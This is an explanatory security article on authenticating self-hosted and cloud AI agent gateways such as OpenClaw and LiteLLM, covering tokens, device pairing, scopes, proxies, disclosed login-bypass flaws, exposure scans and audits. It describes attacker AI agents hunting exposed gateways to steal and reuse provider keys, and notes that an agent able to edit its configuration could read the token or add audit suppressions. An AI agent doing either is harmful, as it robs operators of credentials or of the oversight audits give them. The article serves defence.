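Logs are a common place to find a caller's key. An incident report in LiteLLM's *20 posts tagged with "security"* describes a bug in how the gateway recorded the results of custom guardrails, an organisation's own checks on prompts and answers. If a guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM saved it along with the Authorization header, which could contain a caller's key in plain text. Administrators could then read the keys in spending logs, and anyone with access to the organisation's monitoring systems could read them in the traces sent there. LiteLLM reported the bug on 18 March 2026 and gave its duration as unknown, so an organisation that used such a guardrail couldn't tell from the report how far back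 to search. A gateway should remove credentials from a request before any logging code receives it.

Hostile code running under the user's own account can usually copy the token, however long it is. Moving the token to an environment variable doesn't help much, since programs under one account can often read each other's variables. OpenClaw's trust model therefore counts anyone who can change the gateway's configuration files as a trusted operator. Untrusted code on the same machine has to run under another account or in a sandbox that can't read the state directory.

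Someone on the network path can also copy the secret if the connection isn't encrypted. WebSocket addresses that begin with wss:// use TLS, the encryption behind https, while ws:// connections are unencrypted. OpenClaw's clients accept unencrypted connections to loopback and to private addresses such as 192.168.1.20. This is harmless on loopback, because the traffic never leaves the machine, but on an office or guest network it exposes a token that gives full control of the agent. The phone apps are stricter and normally allow unencrypted connections only to loopback.

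TLS encrypts the connection, but the client must also verify which server it is connected to. The operator can give the client a hash of the gateway's certificate, called a fingerprint, and the client then rejects any other certificate. This is most useful for a private gateway whose certificate no public authority has signed.

Replacing a secret, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen copy works. In OpenClaw's checklist, the operator sets a new secret, updates the remote clients and then confirms that the old secret no longer works. People tend to skip the last step, but it matters because the gateway doesn't always apply the new secret automatically. A new token in the configuration takes effect immediately if the authentication mode stays the same, but a new password in an environment variable takes effect only after the gateway restarts with the updated variable. An operator who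 edits the variable without restarting the gateway may leave the stolen password working for weeks.

### Paired device keys

A paired device proves its identity with a private key that it never sends. When a client connects to OpenClaw for the first time, the process works like this:

1. The gateway sends the client a challenge, which is a value it uses only for that connection.
2. The client signs the challenge together with the role and permissions it wants. It sends the signature along with the shared token or password.
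3. The gateway checks the signature. If it doesn't recognise the device, it holds the request until an operator approves it. The request expires after five minutes.
4. After approval, the gateway gives the device its own token, which is valid only for the approved role and permissions.

Someone who records this exchange can't reuse the signature, because the next connection has a different challenge. The device can present its own token on later connections, so it no longer needs the shared secret. If a phone goes missing, the operator can revoke its token without changing anything on other devices.

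A stolen shared token alone doesn't let a thief connect a remote WebSocket client, because the thief's device also needs approval. The HTTP interfaces don't require device approval, and they give anyone with the shared secret full operator access, including the power to approve devices. After a theft, the operator should therefore replace the token and check the list of approved devices for unfamiliar ones.

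The automatic approval of loopback connections also applies to those that arrive through an SSH tunnel. OpenClaw's *Node pairing* justifies this by saying that someone with ordinary SSH access could read the shared token anyway. That is true of a personal laptop, but not of an SSH key that allows only port forwarding or a Mac with several users. For these cases, OpenClaw provides the setting `autoApproveLocal: false`, which requires approval for every new device.

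Two past flaws let clients skip pairing. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j*, the gateway in versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24 granted administrator permissions to a client that requested them with the shared secret and a new device key, before anyone had approved the device. The client's signature was valid, but it proved only that the client held a key it had just made. GitLab's *GHSA-3cvx-236h-m9fj* (2026) describes an option that let the control page log in over unencrypted HTTP without the usual pairing. Browsers can now pair over unencrypted HTTP too, but anyone who can read the traffic can still get the shared secret.

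### Narrower permissions

OpenClaw calls a device's permissions scopes. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* defines these six:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| operator.read | Reading status, logs and sessions |
| operator.write | Sending messages, using tools and passing commands to nodes, as well as reading |
| operator.approvals | Answering requests to run commands or use plugins |
| operator.pairing | Approving, removing and managing devices |
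| operator.talk.secrets | Reading the voice settings, including the secrets in them |
| operator.admin | Everything above, plus changes to the configuration and updates |

An operator approving a new device can't give it more permissions than they hold. The gateway also checks some individual actions. For example, a client needs only the write scope to send a chat message, but it needs the administrator scope if the message contains the command that changes the configuration.

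Scopes are useful for a wall display that only shows the gateway's status, since a thief who copied the display's token couldn't send commands. They protect much less against a hostile person with the write scope, who can ask the agent to use its tools. An agent outside a sandbox can read the shared token from the configuration file or edit the file. OpenClaw therefore describes scopes as guardrails within a group whose members trust one another.

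LiteLLM depends more heavily on permissions, because many applications and employees share one gateway. The limits on its virtual keys are useful only if the gateway enforces them. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that CVE-2026-35029 let anyone with an account change the running configuration and potentially run code on the server, because the gateway authenticated callers but didn't check whether they were administrators.

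The security company Check Point published the details in October and gives 1.83.9 as the first version with fixes for this flaw and a related one, but LiteLLM had listed CVE-2026-35029 as fixed in 1.83.0. Version 1.83.9 is the safer minimum, although other flaws now require a much newer release. Check Point also advises operators to log in as a restricted user and try the forbidden actions. That test would have exposed the missing check, which a review of the configured roles couldn't have done.

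### Identity from a trusted proxy

A company may want its employees to use their normal work accounts instead of a shared token. In OpenClaw's trusted-proxy mode, an employee signs in at a reverse proxy, which adds a header with the employee's email address and forwards the request to the gateway. The gateway checks that the connection came from the proxy's address and compares the email address in the header with a list of permitted users.

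The gateway relies on the proxy's statement that the employee logged in and receives no proof of it, so the method is safe only if nobody can reach the gateway except through the proxy, and if the proxy removes any identity header the visitor wrote. The forged forwarding headers described earlier show how easily this goes wrong. By default, OpenClaw refuses this mode for a proxy on the gateway's own machine, where any local program could imitate the proxy. It also won't start if the operator has configured a shared token alongside trusted-proxy mode, because a local request might then be accepted through a route the operator hadn't intended.

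If the list of permitted users is empty, the gateway lets in everyone the proxy accepts. If the proxy accepts any account from a public login provider, almost anyone could get in. OpenClaw recommends naming the permitted users. Its audit command marks trusted-proxy mode as a critical finding even when the operator has set it up correctly, as a reminder that the gateway's security depends on the proxy.

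Unlike the shared secret, this method can narrow the permissions of a single HTTP request. A header in the request lists the requested scopes, and the gateway grants no others. If the header is missing, the caller usually gets the full default set. A client that writes its own header can leave it out, so an operator who wants to enforce a limit should have the proxy set the header.

A browser adds another risk because it stays logged in to the proxy. According to OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), OpenClaw could skip its origin check in this mode when a request carried proxy headers. A page on an unrelated website could then open a WebSocket through the proxy and get an administrator session as the logged-in user. The proxy would identify that user correctly, even though the user hadn't sent the request. OSV rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10.

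### Identity from a private network

Tailscale records which user owns each device in a tailnet. When a user opens OpenClaw's control page through Tailscale Serve, Tailscale adds the user's login name and the device's address to the request. OpenClaw looks up the address's owner through the Tailscale service on its own machine and, if the owner matches the login name, accepts the user without a token.

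The lookup makes the header much harder to forge than an ordinary proxy's, and OpenClaw accepts the header only on the separate port it sets up for Tailscale. A program on the gateway's machine could still connect to that port and imitate Tailscale, so OpenClaw tells operators who may run untrusted code there to turn this method off by setting allowTailscale to false and requiring a token or password.

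The resulting access covers only the control page's WebSocket connection and profile pictures. The browser still needs a device key, but the user can skip the usual pairing.

### When a failed check counts as a login

CVE-2026-59822 shows how a gateway can check every caller's key and still let everyone in. LiteLLM's MCP endpoint accepted either a LiteLLM key or an OAuth token in the same Authorization header. A service such as GitHub issues an OAuth token so that a program can act for a user, and LiteLLM was supposed to pass that token on to the service.

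Shriki found the fault in the code that distinguished LiteLLM keys from OAuth tokens for outside services. The gateway first tested the token as a LiteLLM key. If the test failed, the gateway treated the token as one for an outside service, discarded the error and created an empty record for the caller. The rest of the gateway treated that empty record as a successful login. A meaningless token also failed the test, so the gateway accepted it just as it accepted a genuine OAuth token.

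A tool behind the gateway that checked the token itself would have rejected the meaningless one. But an MCP server can also run with credentials that the gateway supplies, and LiteLLM has a setting that opens a server to all keys. LiteLLM counted the empty record as a key, so an attacker's access depended on which tools the operator had opened this way. For example, the attacker could have read appointments through a calendar tool or run queries through a database tool.

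According to Corgea, CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 2 September 2026. Shriki's team recorded attacks on decoy servers it had set up.

A gateway should refuse a request unless the login check succeeds, even when the check fails because a database doesn't answer or the token is of an unknown type. If the gateway has to pass on tokens for other services, it can take them in a separate header and still require its own key. Callers then have to send two credentials, which is inconvenient, but the gateway no longer has to work out whether a token that fails its check was meant for another service.

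### Checking one route and serving another

A route is the part of a web address that selects a function, such as creating a key. Web services usually leave a few routes public and require a login for the others. LiteLLM's Host-header flaw arose because the gateway worked out the route twice, in different ways.

The gateway used the path in the request to choose which function to run. It decided whether the route needed a login by checking a full address that Starlette, the web framework, had rebuilt from the path and the Host header, which the caller controls. OSV's *CVE-2026-48710* explains that a malformed Host header could make the rebuilt address contain a different path from the one in the request. The gateway could then apply the rule for a public route and run a protected management function.

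LiteLLM's *Authentication Bypass via Host Header Injection* limits the danger to deployments that met three conditions: the organisation ran the gateway and not only the library, the version was older than 1.84.0, and untrusted clients could reach the gateway. Every outdated gateway on the public internet met all three, so the flaw was more common than this list makes it sound. MITRE's record rates the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

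The attacker's Host header also had to reach the gateway unchanged. A proxy that accepts only known host names could block it, but one that forwards the visitor's header as is, a common nginx setting, might let it through. LiteLLM recommends filtering host names only as a stopgap until the operator can update.

LiteLLM fixed the reported problem by using the path from the request for both decisions. It then searched the gateway for other code that took a route from the rebuilt address, and changed that code in the follow-up releases. Fixing Starlette alone would have stopped the malformed headers, but the gateway would still have had two versions of the route that could differ for some other reason.

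The safest design applies one check to every route and attaches the login requirement to each function. A new function then requires a login unless its developer marks it as public, and the gateway doesn't need to compare addresses.

Changes an intruder made through a management route remain after the gateway is updated. LiteLLM advises operators of exposed gateways to replace keys created during the exposure and to search the management logs for unfamiliar users and settings. Otherwise, an attacker who had created a valid key could keep using it on the repaired gateway.

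### Default keys and missing settings

Some of the LiteLLM gateways in Shriki's scan had a default master key. A gateway set up this way requires a key and rejects wrong ones, so it appears to work normally. If the operator had configured no authentication, LiteLLM gave every caller the administrator role.

Administrator access exposed more than the model budget. LiteLLM let administrators submit Python code for custom guardrails, and a flaw in that feature, CVE-2026-59821, let them run commands on the server with full system rights. The attack nominally required an administrator's key, but anyone who could connect to a gateway with the default key or no authentication had the necessary access.

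LiteLLM fixed the flaw that gave unauthenticated callers the administrator role together with the guardrail flaw, but the administrator flaw never got a CVE number, so a dependency audit can't find it. An audit can't find a default key either, because the key is in the operator's configuration, not in the package.

A gateway should therefore have no working default secret, and it should not start if the setting is missing. Defaults are usually justified as a way to let people try the software without first reading about keys. OpenClaw's set-up process meets that need well by generating a random token. Its list of rejected placeholders is weaker protection, because it can include the examples OpenClaw has published but not a widely copied one from someone else's blog post.

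### Exemptions for trusted addresses

The Canvas component of OpenClaw shows pages that the agent has written. Before version 2026.3.23, the function that controlled access to it approved any request that came directly from the same machine, without checking the token, as OSV's *GHSA-6mqc-jqh6-x8fc* (2026) describes.

OSV's *CVE-2026-35634* (2026) rates the flaw a modest 5.1 out of 10. The attacker already had to run something on the machine, and the record lists only limited harm to confidentiality and integrity. OpenClaw removed the exemption and added an automatic test that sends a local request without credentials and expects a refusal. The test matters as much as the fix, because a developer who found the token inconvenient could easily restore the exemption.

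OpenClaw meant to accept a Tailscale identity without a token only for the control page's WebSocket connection. GitLab's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026) reports that versions before 2026.2.21 also accepted it on HTTP routes that should have required a token or password. Someone on a trusted network could therefore use those routes without either.

Databases rate the severity of this flaw differently. GitLab's score is 5.3 out of 10, based on some harm to integrity but none to confidentiality. The score in OSV's *CVE-2026-32045* (2026) is 8.2, based on harm to confidentiality but none to integrity. Neither assessment fits well, because a caller who gets past an agent gateway's login can probably both read data and issue commands. The higher score is the better guide for a tailnet that a whole company shares, but the flaw mattered less to someone whose tailnet contained only their own devices.

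This case complicates the advice to use one check for all routes, because an exemption in a shared check applies to every route that uses it. OpenClaw's fix, which Miggo's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* reproduces, keeps the shared check but turns the Tailscale exemption off by default. The code for the control page's WebSocket must enable it explicitly, so a new HTTP route doesn't get it by accident.

A caller's network address should never replace the credential. OpenClaw still treats loopback callers more leniently when it counts wrong guesses and approves devices. These exemptions are easier to defend than the one for Canvas because the caller still needs the token or password. On a shared server, the operator can turn both off, but another local program could then lock out the operator's own client by deliberately guessing wrong.

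Testing only with a request that has no key can miss these flaws. On LiteLLM's MCP endpoint, the faulty code ran only when the caller sent an Authorization header, so a test without one would have missed it. A developer or operator should try each route with no credential, a meaningless one, a revoked one and any example key from the documentation, both from the gateway's own machine and from another. The gateway should refuse all of them except on routes meant to be public.

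## When a gateway should require authentication

Some developers turn off authentication on a gateway that only their own computer can reach, but this is rarely safe. A gateway should require authentication if any condition in this table holds.

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The gateway listens on an address other than loopback | Any device that can send traffic to that address can connect |
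| A proxy, tunnel or published container port leads to the gateway | Outside requests can arrive even if the gateway listens only on 127.0.0.1 |
| Other users or untrusted programs share the machine | A loopback port has no owner, so any account can connect to it |
| A browser runs on the machine, or on a computer with a tunnel to it | A page from any website can try to connect |
| The gateway can run commands, change its own settings, or reveal or spend credentials | A single accepted request can cost the operator the machine, an account or a lot of money |

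OpenClaw meets the condition about commands under its default settings, so it should require authentication, apart from the exception described below. The conditions about addresses, users and browsers matter more for simpler services, such as a gateway that only passes prompts to a free model on the same computer.

A powerful gateway should require a token even when only one person can connect to it, because others may gain access without anyone touching the gateway. A colleague might get an account on the machine, or the owner might open a tunnel for an afternoon and forget to close it. A token that is already in place covers these changes, so the operator doesn't have to notice each one in time. Without a token, missing a change can do serious harm. According to OpenClaw's documentation, for example, HTTP callers on a gateway without authentication get full operator rights unless they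 ask for narrower ones.

A published example key doesn't satisfy the rule, because strangers know it too.

### When an open loopback gateway is acceptable

Suppose a build server tests a new chat plugin. It starts a gateway in a fresh container, connects it to a fake model that returns prepared answers, sends ten messages from a script in the same container and then deletes the container. The gateway can run commands, but they affect only that temporary container. If the container holds no real keys, has no browser, can't reach the company's network and has no published port, requiring a token would protect nothing of value.

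A short test on a single-user machine can also run without authentication if there is no browser or forwarding and the gateway has no valuable credentials and no tools that could damage the machine, but few laptops meet these conditions.

OpenClaw's *Security Guide* allows the authentication mode "none" only for local development, and never on a gateway that listens on a network address. In a container, the operator has to explicitly set the gateway to listen on loopback.

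The test also has to be short. A developer who leaves the gateway running may log in to a model provider the next day, and the gateway will then hold credentials worth stealing. Keeping the test configuration in a separate file makes it less likely that someone copies the "none" setting to a real server.

### The case for leaving a personal gateway open

Some developers would extend this exception to any personal computer. They want a local gateway to work as soon as they install it, without copying a token into every script, editor plugin and browser. They also point out that a gateway without a token has no token to leak through a log, a screenshot or a backup. Finally, a token does little against malware running under the user's account, because the malware can read the token and most of what it protects. On this view, the operating system account is the main security boundary, and a second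 login inside it adds little protection.

The main reason to require a gateway token on a personal computer is to keep out web pages, sandboxed programs and other users' accounts. A token does not stop malware that runs unsandboxed under the user's own account, because that malware can usually read the token.

A token can protect a gateway even if attackers can steal it. In January 2026, attackers could steal OpenClaw's token through the user's browser. But the gateway didn't check the origin of WebSocket connections, so if it hadn't required a token, any website could have connected directly. Leaks are a better argument against a password that someone also uses elsewhere, since a leak would then expose other accounts. A random token avoids that problem.

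Convenience is a fair but minor reason not to require authentication. OpenClaw generates a token during set-up, and the command `openclaw doctor --generate-gateway-token` creates one later if it is missing. However, someone who connects many tools to the gateway still has to give each of them the token.

Relying on Origin and Host checks without a token is reasonable only if a failure would do little harm, so the short test still applies. In principle, a gateway that refuses every unknown origin and host name keeps web pages out, and a machine with one user and no untrusted programs has few other hostile callers. But OpenClaw's own Origin check was missing or incomplete in three of the flaws described earlier, and a token gives the owner a second barrier when a check like this fails.

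Developers who dislike secrets have a better option in a Unix domain socket, as long as they don't need the web interface.

### What scans of public gateways found

The case for an open gateway also depends on the gateway staying on loopback, and many don't. Of the 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways in Shriki's scan, 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no authentication. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the count as 294. Its headline attributes all of them to the default key, but Shriki's figure includes gateways that required no key.

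This is the most useful of the scans because it shows whether a stranger could get into a gateway, not just whether the gateway responded. The other 90.4% were not necessarily safe, since hundreds of the gateways had the MCP login flaw. Updating would not have protected all of the 294 either. LiteLLM lets an administrator forward requests to any address, and an attacker who knows the master key can use this to obtain credentials for the surrounding cloud account. LiteLLM's developers don't consider this a flaw and haven't changed it.

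*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. The 2% figure is a poor estimate of how many services had any authentication, because many services show a public start page and ask for a key or password only when a visitor tries to do something, and a test for an HTTP gate can miss that kind of login.

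Censys, a company that scans all public IPv4 addresses, produced a larger count. It found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*). The automation platform n8n accounted for 113,926 of them, more than twice as many as second-place OpenClaw, which therefore had fewer than 57,000. Censys notes that exposure alone doesn't prove a server is vulnerable. An OpenClaw gateway that refuses everyone without a token could still be in the count.

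The security company Intruder tested exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. It sent the single word "Hello" to those that had a model connected. An answer proves that a stranger can use the model, which an open port alone does not prove.

These scans can't reach a gateway that listens only on loopback with nothing forwarding to it, so they can't measure how many such gateways exist, how many lack authentication or how often websites attack them. They also can't measure what share of all operators expose a gateway by mistake, because nobody knows how many private gateways exist. The evidence for requiring authentication on loopback comes from demonstrated attacks on OpenClaw, which prove that a web page could take over a gateway but not how often this happened.

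### Automated searches for exposed gateways

CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported in November 2026 that attackers were running campaigns with ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents test systems for weaknesses. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy servers captured requests from these agents.

The decoys posed as services that run language models, and the attackers' agents used them as their own model. An agent sends its instructions and much of its history with each request to a model, so Amazon received both. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reports that Amazon found the agents looking for LiteLLM, One API, Dify, Open WebUI and similar programs, taking the provider keys stored there, testing them and pooling the ones that worked. The attackers then used the stolen keys to pay for the models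 that ran the next searches.

The agents graded a lead as level 1, a key they had used in a successful call as level 2, and a find with a measurable payoff, such as readable data or a balance to spend, as level 3. They treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value, perhaps because the owner or another thief would probably have found them already.

Most of the methods were simple. The agents tried default administrator passwords, including LiteLLM's default master key, and looked for management pages without a login and unfinished installations, where the first visitor can claim the administrator account. The operator therefore has to enable authentication before a gateway goes online, and should finish the set-up on loopback. A login would not have stopped every method, because the agents also tried known software flaws and keys that developers had left in public files.

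The agents found some targets in certificate logs. When an operator gets an ordinary web certificate for agent.example, the issuer normally records the name in a public log. An obscure name therefore gives a public gateway little protection, although the gateway still needs encryption.

Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that this evidence comes from decoys, not from investigations at the victims. The notes mentioned hundreds of targets, but the attackers may not have breached all of them, and an agent's record of its own success may be wrong. The notes are good evidence of what attackers look for but weak evidence of how many gateways they broke into.

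The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice dated 5 December, describes wider campaigns with ARTEX and similar tools since at least October, including against government bodies. According to the notice, such agents quickly change requests that fail and reuse credentials they have just found. Some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex" in the field that names the client program. Searching a gateway's logs for it takes a minute, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that no attack occurred, because attackers can change that field.

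### A laptop

On a laptop, OpenClaw meets the conditions about browsers and commands even if it listens only on loopback and nobody else uses the machine. The owner should keep the loopback binding and the token generated during set-up, rather than switch to a memorable password. The owner should also install updates, because the January flaw leaked even strong tokens.

If several people have accounts on the laptop, the owner should also turn off automatic approval of local devices and make sure other accounts can't read OpenClaw's state directory.

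Laptops also join other people's networks. On macOS, OpenClaw's discovery plugin starts automatically and announces the gateway to nearby devices. By default, the announcement includes the gateway's role, port and type of connection. A fuller mode adds a file path that reveals the owner's username. Neither mode lets anyone log in. People who use the gateway only from the laptop itself don't need the announcements and can turn them off.

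### A home server reached through a tunnel

Suppose OpenClaw runs on a small home computer with no screen or browser, and the owner reaches it from a laptop through SSH. The gateway listens only on loopback, and only the owner has an SSH key. The gateway should require a token even though the owner already logs in through SSH.

Programs and web pages open on the laptop can also try to connect through the tunnel, so the home server needs token authentication even though it has no browser.

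OpenClaw's check for forwarding headers doesn't help here, because SSH adds none. In "none" mode, the gateway would accept whatever came through the tunnel.

Tailscale Serve is more convenient on a phone because the owner can open the control page without typing a token. If relatives' devices are in the same tailnet, the tailnet's access rules should let only the owner's devices reach the gateway.

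OpenClaw's guide also includes a recipe for a Cloudflare Tunnel, which gives the gateway a public web address. The guide lists the tunnel as one of several ways to set up encryption, but it exposes the gateway much more than SSH or Serve does, and few people need a public address to reach an assistant at home. OpenClaw's exposure runbook treats public access as rare and high-risk, and requires rate limits, strict lists of permitted users, a sandbox for the agent and a proxy that checks each user's identity.

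Old instructions are a risk too. The same guide's sample nginx configuration appends the visitor's address to any forwarding header the visitor sent. OpenClaw's current documentation gives that line as an example of what not to do. Anyone who set up a proxy from the older guide should check their configuration for it.

### A shared company gateway

A company gateway usually listens on a network address, serves many people and holds the keys for every model provider. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* identifies this concentration of credentials as one of the two properties that attract attackers. Such a gateway clearly needs authentication, but it is harder to decide how finely it should distinguish between callers.

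A single token for the whole company keeps strangers out, but it gives an intern's script the same rights as the finance system, and replacing it interrupts everyone. It also hides who did what. In IDM's *Every AI Request Gets a Name Attached*, Max Baumgarten, a security engineer at the logistics company Flexport, says that shared keys "make it almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service". Flexport was an early user of the Cloudflare product the article describes, but shared keys cause this problem on any gateway.

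With LiteLLM, each application should have its own virtual key and budget, and only administrators should hold the master key. Employees can sign in with their work accounts through a proxy. Cloudflare supports this by placing its AI Gateway behind Access, its login service. According to *Identity-aware controls are now available in AI Gateway* (2026), the gateway can then include each employee's identity in logs and set individual spending limits.

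The management interface needs stricter limits than the model interface. An application that only requests answers doesn't need to reach the page where administrators add tools or change keys, so a firewall can restrict that page to a few administrators' machines. This also limits the damage if an application's key leaks.

Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM in which a malicious program read the gateway's environment variables and picked out provider keys, the master key and database passwords. It had three ways of sending them out, in case one was missing or blocked, so a company should limit outgoing connections by destination, not by program. The company should set spending limits at the model providers as well as in the gateway, because a thief with a provider key can bypass the gateway.

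With OpenClaw, employees who don't trust one another still need separate gateways, even if each has an individual login.

### Defaults in four gateways

Many operators never change the settings a program comes with, so the defaults decide whether the rule holds for them.

| Gateway | Where it listens by default | Authentication by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Loopback, or all interfaces in a container | On, with a token that set-up generates |
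| LiteLLM | All IPv4 interfaces | Depends on the operator setting a master key |
| Bifrost | Localhost as an ordinary program, all interfaces in the official image | Off for the management interface when JFrog disclosed its flaw in September 2026 |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | A public address that Cloudflare runs | Cloudflare credentials for the REST interface, with an Access login as an option |

OpenClaw has the best default of the three self-hosted programs because it refuses connections when its authentication setting is missing. LiteLLM no longer makes every caller an administrator in that case, but an operator should still confirm that the gateway rejects model requests sent without a key.

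Bifrost's open management interface was risky even on localhost if the computer had a browser, and the official image exposed it more widely. A developer can prevent that wider exposure by making the program refuse to start if it would listen beyond loopback without authentication. OpenClaw does this, so its wider binding in containers is less dangerous than Bifrost's.

Cloudflare hosts its gateway, so customers can't restrict it to loopback. Cloudflare automatically creates a gateway called "default" when a customer sends a request that names it. The gateway's newer REST interface uses Cloudflare authentication for every model provider, according to Cloudflare's documentation. With the older provider-specific addresses, the token in a request may be the model provider's key, so a successful request with a token doesn't prove that the gateway authenticates callers. A customer with an older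 gateway can check by sending a request without Cloudflare credentials.

### Protocol guidance and European law

Under the 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol specification, a server that uses HTTP must check the Origin header. It should also authenticate all connections and, if it runs locally, listen only on 127.0.0.1. The protocol's security guidance recommends that local servers preferably communicate through standard input and output, which opens no port that a web page could reach. If a local server uses HTTP, the guidance recommends requiring a token or using a Unix domain socket with restricted access.

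This guidance supports requiring authentication on loopback, but only as a recommendation, so a server can follow the protocol without authentication. It also covers only MCP connections, so it applies to LiteLLM's MCP endpoint but not to OpenClaw's own WebSocket.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is binding but less specific. It requires products with digital elements to have a secure default configuration, protect against unauthorised access through suitable means such as authentication, and limit the ways an attacker can reach them. These duties depend on the manufacturer's assessment of the risks, and the Act doesn't mention loopback. A manufacturer could argue that a harmless local test tool needs no login, but would find it much harder to defend a container image whose management interface accepts commands from anyone on the network.

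Most of the Act's requirements apply from December 2027 under the adopted text. They cover open-source software that a company supplies commercially, but not hobby projects that nobody makes money from, so operators can't assume that every gateway they download will have to meet them.

### Checking the rule with a configuration audit

A configuration audit examines a program's settings rather than its package versions. OpenClaw's `openclaw security audit` command checks the gateway's authentication and network exposure, the rules on who may message the agent, and the protection of stored credentials. For example, it reports a blank token as critical. The `--deep` option also tests the running gateway.

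OpenClaw's runbook tells operators to run the audit before they open any access and again after each change. They should fix critical findings first and write down why they accept any remaining warning. The runbook also recommends changing one control at a time, then confirming that a permitted client can connect and an unauthorised one can't. If an operator adds a proxy, a new chat channel and a shell tool at once, it is hard to tell which caused a new finding.

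The --fix option applies some repairs automatically. The --json option produces output that a script can read, so a team can stop a deployment when the audit reports a critical finding, which makes the rule hard for a hurried developer to skip.

OpenClaw lets operators suppress findings they have accepted, but the audit report still shows a notice that suppressions exist. When that notice appears, a deployment script should prompt someone to review the hidden findings. The audit should also run from an account the agent can't control, since an agent that can edit the configuration could add a suppression itself.

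OpenClaw's documentation lists only six items that its check for dangerous settings tracks, but many more settings have "dangerously" in their names. The one that lets the agent's browser reach private networks, for example, isn't among the six. Searching the configuration file for "dangerously" takes a few seconds and finds the settings that the check misses.

The audit also can't check every condition in the rule from OpenClaw's settings. These show the binding and the authentication mode, but not a forwarding rule on the router, a published port on the container's host, an SSH tunnel or a browser on the laptop at the tunnel's other end. Under the runbook, operators record the gateway's address, authentication mode, chat channels and the agent's credentials before a change. They should also record proxies, tunnels, published ports and user accounts.

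If the audit or an outside test shows that the gateway is exposed, the runbook's emergency configuration returns it to loopback, turns off the WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack channels, and blocks the agent from running commands. This limits the damage while the operator closes the outside route and replaces credentials.

A team that uses LiteLLM or Bifrost can add an authentication check to its deployment script. For LiteLLM, the script can stop if the master key is missing or matches a published example. For Bifrost, the script can send a management request without credentials and stop if the gateway accepts it. It should send this request from both the host and another machine.
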